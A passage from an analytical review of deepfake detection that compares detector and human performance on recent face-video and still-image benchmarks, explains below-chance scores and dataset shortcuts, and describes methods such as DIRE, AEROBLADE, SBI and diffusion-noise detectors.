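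Even when generators leave the same trace, a detector may not rely on it. A network can reach high accuracy in training by learning the colours, contrast or textures typical of one version of a generator, which customisation changes. In FF5, resizing may also have obscured the grid pattern left by the decoder, since Petrželková and Čech aligned and cropped every face before reducing it to 224 by 224 pixels.

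### File format, resolution and content

The "real" class explanation does not fully account for the scores above that are far below 50%. A detector that found no useful trace in unfamiliar fakes would rank them about level with photographs and score about 50%. Xception, trained on diffusion swaps, scored 10% on edits. Reversing its answers would give 90%, so it had found a consistent difference between the edits and the photographs, but it usually ranked the edits as more likely to be real.

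The differences a detector learns between real and fake images may have nothing to do with how the fakes were made. Suppose the photographs in a training set are JPEG files and the fakes are uncompressed. A network can then learn that traces of compression mean "real". On a test set with the same imbalance, it will seem to recognise fakes from every new generator, so its score will be too high. If the new fakes are compressed and the photographs are not, it will rank the fakes as more likely to be real than the photographs and score near zero. A difference in resolution can have the same effect.

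Blurring DeepFakeFace images raised RECCE's AUROC on Stable Diffusion pictures from 35% to 59% and lowered it on InsightFace swaps from 63% to 51%. The original below-chance score of 35% must therefore have depended partly on fine detail, perhaps because the generated pictures were sharper than the celebrity photographs.

Content and picture quality also affect detection. Abdullah and colleagues argue that the data Ojha and colleagues used for their detector controlled for neither. The generated pictures were visibly worse than the photographs, so a detector could have separated the two sets by quality. The criticism about content is weaker, because Ojha and colleagues generated their LDM, Glide and DALL·E Mini test pictures from the captions of real ones. When Abdullah and colleagues generated better images, also from captions, the same pretrained features no longer separated real from fake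 cleanly.

Ricker and colleagues compared GAN and diffusion images of the same subject, bedrooms. The GAN detectors still did worse on the diffusion images, so model family probably has its own effect. However, results also varied widely by subject when the type of generator stayed the same. Their best detector's AUROC on images from the diffusion model ADM was 77.8% for bedrooms, 60.2% for cats and 56.1% for horses. That range is wider than the average gap between GANs and diffusion models.

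A detector's performance can also vary widely between tests on diffusion-generated faces. The Mandelli detector's AUROC was between 63% and 73% in tests by Ricker and colleagues, but between 97.9% and 100% in tests by Lu and Ebrahimi. Ricker and colleagues compared the fakes with FFHQ portraits, while Lu and Ebrahimi used CelebA-HQ portraits. The two teams also describe the detector's training data differently, so they may have used different versions. Lu and Ebrahimi say theirs was trained only on GAN faces. If so, a GAN-trained detector can recognise diffusion faces almost perfectly under some conditions, and its score on one benchmark poorly predicts its performance on another.

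## How detectors and people perform on current face video

Most of the tests in the previous section used still images, many of them from generators now several years old. Four benchmarks published since 2025 include newer video, and three of them record which generator made each clip.

### DF26: nine detectors against seven video models

DF26, published in September 2026, compares the 2,420 generated clips of public speakers mentioned earlier with 271 real ones. Shykula and colleagues matched the two sets by having an AI model write each prompt from four frames of a real clip. The three open generators also made a second version that starts from the real clip's first frame. All clips last five seconds and have the same resolution and file format, with no sound or on-screen text, so a detector can't rely on captions or differences in size.

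All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, and Shykula and colleagues used them unchanged. The table gives their AUROCs and, for comparison, includes results on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking heads.

| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26, all clips | Worst result on one generator | Best result on one generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% | 20.5% (Grok Imagine) | 76.5% (HunyuanVideo, text) |
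| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% | 26.7% (Veo 3.1) | 92.9% (Wan 2.2, text) |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% | 58.6% (Wan 2.2, text) | 88.3% (Wan 2.6) |
| GenD-CLIP | 85.2% | 54.2% | 35.5% (Wan 2.2, text) | 73.9% (HunyuanVideo, text) |
| GenD-DINO | 82.6% | 54.7% | 34.7% (Wan 2.2, text) | 76.6% (Wan 2.6) |
| DFD-HR | 81.6% | 63.5% | 43.9% (Grok Imagine) | 84.5% (HunyuanVideo, text) |
| FSFM | 79.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% (Grok Imagine) | 75.4% (HunyuanVideo, text) |
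| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% | 13.6% (Grok Imagine) | 68.8% (HunyuanVideo, text) |
| ForAda | 75.6% | 56.6% | 38.9% (Grok Imagine) | 78.0% (HunyuanVideo, text) |

DFD-FCG was the best detector on Celeb-DF++ but did no better than guessing on DF26. GenD-PE, which two of DF26's authors helped develop, did best on DF26, averaging 72.7% with every generator weighted equally.

The data don't support attributing the drop to the move from GANs to diffusion. The fakes in FaceForensics++ come from an autoencoder, graphics methods and a learned texture renderer. Celeb-DF++ already includes some diffusion and flow-matching methods among its 22. DF26 identifies its closed models only by name, so readers can't assign their results to a model family from the benchmark alone.

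The kind of forgery also changed. In FaceForensics++ and most face swaps, an altered face sits in a real video, and the join between them can reveal the fake. In DF26, a model generated the whole picture, so there is no such join. Because the benchmark introduces both a new kind of scene and new generators, its results can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

Shykula and colleagues suggest that the generator matters more than the setting, because DFD-FCG scored about 50% on casual clips, studio interviews and official statements alike. PwTF-DVD's scores varied more, from 60.1% on casual clips to 72.3% on official statements. However, none of the official-statement clips came from closed models, because of restrictions on the platform the researchers used. PwTF-DVD's higher score on those clips may simply reflect the absence of some difficult generators.

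### Why a detector can score below 50%

An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually rates real clips as more likely to be fake than actual fakes. Suppose it gives two real clips fakeness scores of 0.3 and 0.5, and two fakes scores of 0.1 and 0.4. The fake scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs of a fake and a real clip (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 25%.

Like the below-chance scores in the previous section, Effort's 13.6% on Grok Imagine means that it detected a consistent difference between real and fake clips but classified it as a sign of authenticity. Picture quality may be the cause. The real clips came from existing video collections, and some had probably been compressed several times, while the fakes came straight from the generator. Shykula and colleagues did not test this explanation.

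Reversing DFD-FCG's answers would raise its score from 20.5% to 79.5% on Grok Imagine but lower it from 76.5% to 23.5% on HunyuanVideo clips made from text. An operator who receives an unlabelled video wouldn't know whether to reverse the answer. DFD-FCG's scores on single generators are often far from 50%, but the high and low scores offset each other, so its overall score is almost exactly 50%.

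### Retraining on one open generator

To test whether the old training data caused the failures, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on official-statement clips from one open model at a time. These clips all started from a real first frame, and each training set had only 71 fakes. The table gives AUROCs on the other two settings, and the last column averages over all the generators.

| Training data | Grok Imagine | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average |
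|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 69.9% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% |

Training on HunyuanVideo raised the detector's score to at least 93.1% on clips from three of the four closed models. Those clips must therefore contain usable traces, and the original detector missed many of them because of its training data. On clips from the fourth model, Kling 3.0, the score fell slightly after training on HunyuanVideo and fell to chance after training on Wan 2.2.

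A developer could not easily have predicted which training clips would help. Wan 2.2 and Wan 2.6 come from the same maker, yet training on Wan 2.2 clips slightly lowered the score on Wan 2.6 clips. Training on LTX 2.3 reduced the score on LTX's own clips made from a first frame from 86.5% to 78.5%, perhaps because 71 examples were too few. The retraining also replaced old face swaps with complete public-speaking scenes, so the gains can't be credited to the newer generator alone.

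Shykula and colleagues also report that video from closed models was harder to detect than video from open ones. The two detectors that analyse movement scored about 22 percentage points lower on the closed models. GenD-PE scored higher on the closed models, averaging about 76% compared with 71% on the open ones, so the gap depends partly on the detector.

### FairTalking-Bench: existing detectors on talking heads

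The clips in FairTalking-Bench, published in November 2026, are closer to older face forgeries because they animate a single portrait. Wu and colleagues gave 2,964 portraits and speech recordings to each of eight talking-head programs, which produced 23,712 fakes. They also collected 2,964 real videos and balanced both groups by race, gender and age.

Of the 17 existing detectors tested, only two had AUROCs above 72%: SBI at 81.04% and AltFreezing at 76.76%. SBI learns from photographs blended with slightly altered copies of themselves, so it needs no deepfakes for training. It has only 17.6 million parameters. Adapter, which builds on a large pretrained vision model and has 435 million, scored 59.74%.

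Accuracy is a misleading measure on this collection because eight of every nine videos are fake. TALL had the highest accuracy of all 17 detectors, 88.54%, but an AUROC of just 35.75%. A program that labelled every video fake would have been right 88.85% of the time. The Wang detector, trained on ProGAN images, had an accuracy of 11.15%, exactly what a program would get by labelling every video real. In earlier tests, it also labelled most diffusion images real.

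Wu and colleagues say in their introduction that FaceForensics++ consists mainly of GAN forgeries, but their comparison of datasets lists it under autoencoders and hand-crafted methods. Twelve of the 17 detectors were trained on it. Their low scores therefore show that detectors trained on old data perform poorly on new talking heads, but are weak evidence about GANs in particular.

### The identity-paired test

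Detectors trained on FairTalking-Bench at first scored almost perfectly on people not seen in training, with an AUROC of 99.98% for Xception and 99.99% for Adapter. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors were also using something besides forgery traces, because the real and fake videos showed different people.

The test paired real videos with fakes of the same people. For a real video of Anna giving a talk, for example, the program takes a picture of her from the same source and the soundtrack of the talk, and generates a fake of her saying the same words. A detector then has to find a difference between two videos of the same person, because it can no longer succeed by learning which sorts of faces appear in real videos.

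| Detector | AUROC, different people | AUROC, same people |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.95% | 46.24% |
| FTCN | 97.97% | 42.20% |
| TALL | 99.91% | 46.44% |
| Adapter | 98.54% | 54.54% |

Both columns use the same real videos, speech and generators. Xception scored 99.98% on the benchmark's standard test set, so pairing lowered its score by almost 54 percentage points. The detectors also failed on people whose videos had been in the training data. Wu and colleagues then filmed 126 volunteers, generated 3,024 paired fakes of them and got similar results, with AUROCs between 37.78% and 50.19%.

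The researchers think the detectors had learned to use identity as a shortcut. That is plausible, but pairing changes more than identity. The unpaired fakes were made from FFHQ portraits, which are sharp still photographs, while the paired fakes were made from frames of the real videos. A detector could have learned to recognise faces that came from high-quality photographs, regardless of identity. The researchers' measurements are consistent with this explanation too. Pairing cut the statistical distance between real and fake faces from 0.0178 to 0.0049, and they note that this distance reflects appearance, pose and image quality as well as identity. A test using fakes made from video frames of other people would separate the two explanations.

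Either way, the near-perfect scores did not come mainly from traces that any fake would contain. This matters most for impersonation, because a forger targeting a politician will often start from a frame of genuine footage, and the detector then has to tell the fake from genuine videos of the same politician.

DF26 allows a partial comparison because half of its open-model clips were generated from the first frame of a real video and so show the same person. GenD-PE, which was trained on other data, averaged about 71% both on these clips and on clips the same models generated from text alone. The shared face therefore did not lower the score of a detector that could not have learned this benchmark's shortcut in training.

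The language of the speech also affected the scores. When Wu and colleagues animated the same portraits with Chinese or Spanish speech instead of English, the AUROCs of the four retrained detectors fell by 3 to 19 percentage points. Since the portraits were the same, the detectors must also have relied on something in how the faces moved.

The makeup of the training data had a smaller effect. With equal numbers of training videos, a demographically balanced set raised the share of fakes that Adapter caught at a 0.1% false alarm rate from 79.88% to 97.75%. But the test set has only 291 real videos, so a 0.1% rate allows no false alarms, and the highest-scoring real video determines the threshold.

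### Are flow-matching fakes harder to detect?

Wu and colleagues conclude that generators based on flow matching may be harder to detect than diffusion-based ones. In one test, they trained detectors on seven of the eight generators and tested them on the eighth. The detector Adapter caught more than 85% of the fakes at a 0.1% false alarm rate, except when the generator left out of training was FLOAT, the only one that uses flow matching. When trained on FLOAT alone, Adapter detected 81.31% of the fakes from the other generators, an unusually high rate for training on a single generator.

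FLOAT alone can't represent a whole family of generators, and it is a particularly weak example because it uses flow matching only for movement. A separate decoder draws the pixels, and that decoder, rather than flow matching, may be why FLOAT's videos are hard to detect.

The test also gave detectors an advantage on some of the diffusion programs. Ditto and JoyVASA both use the LivePortrait renderer, which leaves much the same pixel traces in their videos, so detectors that had never trained on Ditto had still learned from similar JoyVASA videos. No program in the training data shared FLOAT's decoder.

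Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three random seeds for each diffusion generator, and the results hardly changed. This rules out an unlucky set of samples as the cause, but the other explanations remain possible. A better test would pair one renderer with two motion generators, one using diffusion and the other flow matching.

### TalkingHeadBench and videos from social media

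In *TalkingHeadBench*, Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) removed the easy fakes before testing. They generated nearly 8,000 talking-head videos and discarded about 63%, mostly for visible flaws such as a warped background or hair that didn't move. They also dropped any video that four existing detectors all confidently identified as fake. The remaining 2,994 fakes are deliberately harder to detect than a forger's average output, though perhaps closer to what a careful forger would publish.

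The researchers trained seven detectors on the collection and tested them with one generator left out at a time. AUROCs often stayed high while detection rates at low false alarm rates fell sharply. On videos from EMOPortraits, for instance, TALL had an AUROC of 97% but caught 70% of the fakes at a 1% false alarm rate and 40% at 0.1%. The 40% figure is uncertain because, even if the test included all 2,312 real videos in the collection, a 0.1% rate would allow only two false alarms.

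The two generators whose fakes were hardest to detect came from different families. The average AUROC across the seven detectors was lowest, at about 87%, on EMOPortraits, which Xiong and colleagues class as non-diffusion. The next lowest was 88%, on Hallo2, a diffusion system. The other four sets, which included both diffusion and non-diffusion fakes, averaged about 95% or 96%.

Xiong and colleagues also mapped which parts of the picture influenced the detectors. As the generators improved, the detectors tended to rely less on the face and more on flaws in the background. A forger could remove those flaws by cropping the video or using a plain wall as the background.

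Laboratory benchmarks may still be easier than material that people encounter online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected images, audio and video that circulated in 2024 and tested open-source detectors on them without retraining. None had an AUROC above 58%. On average, video detectors lost 50% of the AUROC they had achieved in their original tests on academic datasets, and image detectors lost 45%. A video detector that had scored 96% would fall to 48% with such a loss, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

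*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that commercial systems did better but still fell short of 90% accuracy. It also cites a Sumsub benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. The 2024 fakes usually have no record of which program made them, so the results describe how well detectors work in practice but not which family of generators causes their errors.

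### How well people recognise fake video

Shykula and colleagues also tested people. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions of 30 silent clips, half of them fake. Each session mixed clips from DF26, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, a collection of face swaps and talking heads.

| Collection | Real clips labelled real | Fake clips labelled fake | Average of the two |
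|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 76.0% | 52.6% | 64.3% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 75.5% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 72.8% | 69.8% | 71.3% |

The researchers call 52.6% barely above chance, but 50% is the wrong comparison. The viewers labelled only 24.0% of DF26's real clips fake. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have labelled about 24% of the fakes fake as well. People could still tell many of the clips apart, though much less reliably than in the older collections. (The published counts for single generators add up to 51.1% rather than 52.6%, which makes little difference.)

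On one generator, LTX 2.3, they were guessing. They labelled 25.2% of its clips fake when the clips started from a real frame, almost the same as the rate for genuine video. The next table gives results for some of the methods.

| Method | Kind of fake | Answers | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFiFace | Face swap, GAN | 48 | 41.7% |
| InSwapper | Face swap, usually classed as a GAN | 46 | 43.5% |
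| SimSwap | Face swap, GAN | 38 | 50.0% |
| BlendFace | Face swap, GAN | 45 | 80.0% |
| EchoMimic | Talking head, diffusion | 69 | 78.3% |
| SadTalker | Talking head, 3D face model | 61 | 80.3% |
| FLOAT | Talking head, flow matching for movement | 75 | 88.0% |
| LivePortrait | Talking head, non-diffusion | 52 | 94.2% |
| LTX 2.3 | Whole scene from a first frame | 107 | 25.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | Whole scene from a first frame | 128 | 33.6% |
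| Veo 3.1 | Whole scene from text | 118 | 47.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | Whole scene from text | 118 | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | Whole scene from text | 125 | 75.2% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Whole scene from text | 132 | 76.5% |

Some older GAN swaps fooled viewers far more often than newer talking heads did. Viewers recognised 45% of the clips from the first three swappers as fake, and 85% of those from the four talking-head programs. Each swapper received fewer than 50 answers, so its individual figure could be off by about 14 percentage points, but the gap between the groups is 40 points. SimSwap fooled viewers about as often as Veo 3.1.

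The likely reason is that a face swap keeps the body, background and head movements of a real video, so only the face can show that the clip is fake. A talking-head program has to animate a still photograph, and a stiff neck or frozen hair may be obvious within five seconds.

A separate study by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. Thirty people rated the realism of silent videos from 1 to 4. The 2019 fakes in FaceForensics++ averaged 2.66, higher than Celeb-DF++ (2.51) and TalkingHeadBench (2.01) but slightly lower than FairTalking-Bench (2.83). Wu and colleagues also point out that faces in FaceForensics++ fill less of the picture, which makes flaws harder to notice.

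Skill in using a program also matters. Viewers recognised 94.2% of the LivePortrait clips in Celeb-DF++ as fake, but 77.3% of those in DeepSpeak v2. The recognition rate for a program therefore also depends on its settings, the source photograph and the surrounding footage.

People and detectors often failed on different clips. Of the seven video models, Grok Imagine was the easiest for people to detect and the hardest for most of the detectors. Viewers could not tell real video from the clips that LTX 2.3 generated from a first frame, yet three detectors had AUROCs between 79% and 84% on those clips. Human reviewers and detectors could therefore each catch some fakes that the other misses.

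### People and still faces from StyleGAN

Before diffusion models became common, psychologists mostly tested people on StyleGAN portraits. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people could not distinguish StyleGAN2 faces from photographs and rated the artificial faces more trustworthy. Participants' accuracy improved with feedback but remained low.

Later studies found that people can do worse than chance. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* describes tests of 664 people on StyleGAN3 portraits. Without training, people with ordinary face-recognition ability spotted 31% of the fakes, and "super-recognisers", who score exceptionally well on face-recognition tests, spotted 41%.

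A general habit of answering "real" could produce low scores like these, so *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* also showed viewers a real and a fake face side by side and asked which was fake. Ordinary viewers still scored below chance, and super-recognisers scored around chance. Psychologists call the tendency to judge fake faces as more real than real ones hyperrealism. It resembles a detector's AUROC below 50%, because viewers respond to an actual difference between the faces but interpret it the wrong way round.

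Brief training on visible rendering errors raised the super-recognisers' detection rate to 64%, and both groups improved by a similar amount. However, Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* notes that the test came immediately after the training, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The trained and untrained groups were also made up of different people.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) at the Australian National University instead directed 45 people's attention to six overall qualities of a face: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Untrained people tend to take good proportions and symmetry as signs of a real person, although both are more common in StyleGAN faces. All the participants improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must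 have started at about 50% or below. A control group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain. An online version of the course also worked.

The course used only StyleGAN faces. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* says the researchers still need to find out whether the training helps people spot faces from other generators.

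### People and still faces from newer generators

There is less evidence on diffusion portraits, and it is less consistent. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. Overall accuracy was 65.5%. Participants labelled about 74% of the photographs real and recognised about 57% of the fakes, close to the results for video in DF26.

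Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism, unlike the StyleGAN studies. People who said they paid attention to smooth skin were more accurate, so smooth skin may be a giveaway. But the difference between the studies can't be attributed to diffusion alone. The Firefly test used only 20 fakes from one program, and its participants were all aged 18 to 30 and had seen labelled examples beforehand. In the earlier test by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy on different kinds of diffusion picture ranged from 28% to 77%, so the method and the selection of pictures can matter more than the family of generator.

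Faces from generators other than StyleGAN can also be hyperrealistic. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants labelled 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic, compared with 38% of the real photographs. The study doesn't establish whether the ChatGPT images came from a diffusion model or from OpenAI's autoregressive generator.

People also overestimate their ability to spot AI faces. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports this result from a test of 125 people, including 36 super-recognisers. James Dunn, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*) that some of the best performers were not super-recognisers. Participants in such studies know that some of the faces are fake, and Ivory and colleagues expect people to do worse in everyday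 life, where they usually have no reason to be suspicious.

Training on StyleGAN faces could even mislead people about newer faces by teaching them to distrust average-looking ones. Earlier studies linked the realism of GAN faces to their average appearance, and the ANU course draws attention to distinctiveness. But Ivory and colleagues found that viewers rated Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than real ones, 3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale.

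## Detection methods that work on diffusion output

Retraining experiments show that diffusion images contain usable traces, but it is hard to train a detector to learn traces that will also appear in the next generator's images. Some researchers use a generator to test the suspect picture, while others control the training data more tightly or build on large vision models. One recent method analyzes how a person's face moves instead of looking for pixel traces.

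### DIRE: regenerating the picture

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, assumed that a diffusion model can reproduce a diffusion image more exactly than a photograph. Their program uses deterministic inversion, $I$, to turn a picture $x$ into noise, then runs the sampler, $R$, to rebuild the picture. It records the error at every pixel:

$$\text{DIRE}(x) = |x - R(I(x))|$$

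The detector rebuilds each picture with the diffusion model ADM, using 20 steps in each direction, and maps the differences between the original and the rebuilt version. A ResNet-50 uses this error map to estimate the probability that the picture is fake. After training on bedroom images from ADM, the detector averaged 99.9% accuracy on images from eight diffusion models, including two versions of Stable Diffusion.

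A difference in file format inflated this result. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, found that the published data stored the error maps of photographs as JPEG files and those of fakes as lossless PNG files, apparently because the code saved each map in the format of its source picture. When they converted the fakes' maps to JPEG too, accuracy on ADM bedrooms fell from 100% to about 50%, and the detector labelled almost every picture real. They then saved half of a set of 1,000 maps from fakes as JPEG files, and the detector labelled nearly all of that half real and nearly all of the other half fake.

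These experiments don't refute the assumption behind DIRE, but they remove the main evidence that the method works on unfamiliar generators. DIRE is also slow. *LaRE²* (2024) reports that computing the error map takes more than two seconds per image, and presents a version that is eight times faster because it measures the error in the compressed representation. *FIRE* (2024) instead looks for the spatial frequencies that a diffusion model rebuilds least accurately. All such methods depend on the model that rebuilds the image, and *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that this model may not suit pictures from an unknown generator.

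### AEROBLADE: using only the autoencoder

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer's own method leaves out the diffusion process. It passes a picture through the encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ of a latent diffusion model and measures how much the picture changes:

$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x,\, D(E(x))\big)$$

The distance $d$ compares the two pictures by the features a vision network extracts from them. AEROBLADE needs no training. An operator only chooses a threshold, and the program flags pictures whose error falls below it.

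This can work for the same reason that rounding a number a second time changes nothing. Rounding 3.7 to 4 changes it by 0.3, but rounding 4 leaves it at 4. A decoder can likewise produce only a limited range of pictures, so reconstructing a photograph changes it to the nearest picture in that range. A picture from the same decoder is already in the range, so reconstruction should change it less.

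An investigator rarely knows which decoder to try, so the program tries several and keeps the smallest error. The table gives average precision on 1,000 generated and 1,000 real pictures. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 99.1% | 77.7% | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 72.2% | 99.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
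| Kandinsky 2.1 | 55.2% | 62.3% | 99.9% | 85.8% |
| Smallest error of the three | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

With the wrong autoencoder, detection performance can drop close to guessing. Midjourney does not publish its autoencoder, but Stable Diffusion 2's gave the smallest error on 99.5% of the Midjourney 5.1 pictures, so the two autoencoders are probably similar. Images would be harder to detect if the company behind the generator trained a different autoencoder and kept it private.

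Adding the diffusion model back for one or two denoising steps made almost no difference to the results, and more steps made them worse. This suggests that most of the useful signal comes from the decoder, at least for latent diffusion.

AEROBLADE's reconstruction error depends partly on how much detail a picture contains, because autoencoders reproduce plain areas well even in real photographs. A softly lit studio portrait with a blurred background may therefore look more like a fake than a busy street scene does. The difference between real and generated pictures was clearest in detailed regions. In tests where Stable Diffusion filled a rectangle in a real photograph, a map of the error often revealed the altered area.

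### Training on decoded photographs

A developer can also use the autoencoder to make training data. The developer labels each photograph $x$ real and its reconstruction $D(E(x))$ fake, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. Anirudh Sundara Rajan, Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for latent diffusion models. Making the fakes takes little compute because no diffusion model has to run.

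If a photograph shows a woman in a red hat, the autoencoder's copy shows the same woman and hat at the same size and with the same crop. If the developer saves both files in the same format, the network can't tell them apart by learning that fakes contain more hats, sharper faces or less compression. It has to learn what the autoencoder changed. This guards against the kind of error that inflated DIRE's results, and against the identity shortcut that researchers suspected in FairTalking-Bench.

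Related methods also run the diffusion model. *FIRE* describes an earlier approach that uses it to make reconstructions that are hard to tell from the originals, then trains a detector to separate the two. B-Free, a 2025 detector, also matches the content of its real and fake training images.

A detector trained on decoded photographs learns the traces of the decoders in its training set. That set has no examples of the errors a denoising network makes, such as weak fine detail, and the detector may miss images from GANs and diffusion models that generate pixels directly. Decoded photographs also tend to lose a little detail, so the detector may partly learn to detect softness, which resizing causes too. However, one training set can cover the many customised versions of Stable Diffusion that share a decoder.

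It is unclear how much a new decoder hurts such a detector. AEROBLADE fails with the wrong autoencoder, but a trained network may learn traces that several decoders share. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer also tested a conventional detector that Corvi and colleagues had trained on 400,000 images, in which the fakes came from the original latent diffusion model. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught at least 99.9% of the images from each of the seven generators, including Kandinsky and three versions of Midjourney, while AEROBLADE caught between 96% and 99.9%. However, the real pictures came from the web, where most photographs are JPEG files, so differences in compression may have made the test easier for both detectors.

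### Adapting large pretrained vision models

Ojha and colleagues' answer to the "sink class" problem was to stop training most of the network. They used CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each image into a list of features $\phi(x)$. They trained only a linear classifier on top:

$$p(\text{fake}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot \phi(x) + b)}}$$

The training data are the same ProGAN images and photographs as before, but training now changes only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The network's features can therefore no longer adapt to ProGAN's particular traces, and they stay broad enough to register differences that ProGAN images don't have.

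In the AEROBLADE tests, the CLIP-based detector caught 59.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.1 images at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 25.6% of images from version 2.1 and 20.5% of those from Midjourney 5.1. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer suggest that it did worse than in its original tests because it was trained on smaller images. Another likely reason is that CLIP was trained to describe what images show, which makes it poorly suited to detecting the faint traces a generator leaves.

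Later detectors adjust the pretrained model slightly. Effort splits each weight matrix into strong and weak components, then freezes the strong ones and trains the rest:

$$W = W_{\text{strong}} + W_{\text{weak}}$$

The strong components hold most of the model's general knowledge, and the weak ones can be used to learn about forgeries. GenD retrains only the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers. Both detectors adjust far fewer parameters than full retraining would, so they are less likely to memorise one set of fakes.

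The choice of pretrained model still matters a great deal, as the gap between the three versions of GenD in DF26 shows. Light adaptation also does not protect a detector from training data in which the real and fake pictures differ in quality.

### Self-blended images: learning to find a seam

SBI, the detector that did best among the existing ones on FairTalking-Bench, trains on fakes made from a single photograph. The program makes two slightly different copies, $x_1$ and $x_2$, perhaps by changing the colour, sharpness or size of one. It then combines them with a soft-edged mask $m$ around the face:

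$$x_{\text{blend}} = m \odot x_1 + (1-m) \odot x_2$$

Suppose one copy is 8 brightness levels lighter than the other. A cheek pixel with the value 150 in the darker copy becomes 158 if it is inside the mask and 154 if it is halfway across the soft edge, while pixels outside the mask keep their original brightness. The original and the blend show the same person and scene, so the network has to detect the mismatch between the face and its surroundings, which resembles the join in a face swap.

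A fully generated frame is like setting $m$ to 1 everywhere in the formula, which removes the boundary. A network that has learned only to find boundaries should therefore fail on fully generated video.

SBI does well on talking heads, possibly because some portrait animators generate only a crop around the face and paste it back into the original photograph, which creates a seam even when the system uses diffusion. A warped face can also be softer than the background. SBI never trained on output from any particular forgery program, so it can't overfit to one.

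SBI may also detect more than seams. Wang, Bao and colleagues ran it on generated images of bedrooms, which contain neither faces nor pasted regions. Its average accuracy was only 58.9%, but it reached 81.0% on images from the latent diffusion model LDM. SBI's training involves shifting and resizing a copy of an image, which requires interpolation and may leave patterns similar to those from a decoder's upsampling. The evidence is weak because the real bedroom images were JPEG files and the generated ones apparently were not.

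### Diffusion noise as a training signal

Qi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise*, also use a diffusion model, but without rebuilding the picture. Their method, Attention-guided Noise Learning, feeds the suspect picture to a frozen copy of ADM as if it were a slightly noisy sample at step 1, and takes a single noise estimate. In Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, the noise at that step has a standard deviation of about 1.3 brightness levels.

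When ADM estimates the noise in a real photograph, it tends to include some fine texture, so the estimate contains faint outlines and patterns. A diffusion image has already been through many denoising steps, which leave less for ADM to remove, so the estimate looks more like random static. This fits the earlier finding that many diffusion models produce too little fine detail.

A ResNet-50 then classifies the noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$. The program also averages the size of the estimate over the three colour channels, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and uses it to weight the ResNet's features $F$:

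$$A = \text{norm}\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |\hat\epsilon_c|\Big), \qquad F' = F \odot A$$

The weighting makes the classifier rely more on areas where ADM found more noise. It helped most when the training and test faces came from different collections. Training on DiffusionFace and testing on DiFF gave 82.6% accuracy with the weighting and 69.2% without it.

Qi and colleagues also trained detectors on one DiffusionFace generator at a time and tested each on all 11. The new method averaged 80.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for DIRE. Excluding tests on the generator used for training, where both methods were nearly perfect, the averages are about 78% and 65%. After training on inpainted faces, however, the new method averaged only 66.1%, compared with 72.0% for DIRE.

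The detector's average precision in the same experiment was 95.6%, much higher than its accuracy. It therefore usually gave fakes higher scores than photographs, but its threshold was often wrong for a new generator.

The results also depend on the noise estimator. On DiFF, average accuracy was 72.5% with a version of ADM trained on general photographs and 66.3% with one trained on faces. Qi and colleagues write that their framework adds no overhead when it runs, but each test picture still needs one pass through ADM. This takes far less computation than DIRE's 40 passes, but more than running a ResNet alone. Compression is a likely weakness, since JPEG can easily change pixels by more than one or two brightness levels.

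### ExposeAnyone: how a particular person moves

*ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) tests whether the person in a video moves like the person the video is supposed to show. The system needs a suspect video with sound and some genuine videos of that person.

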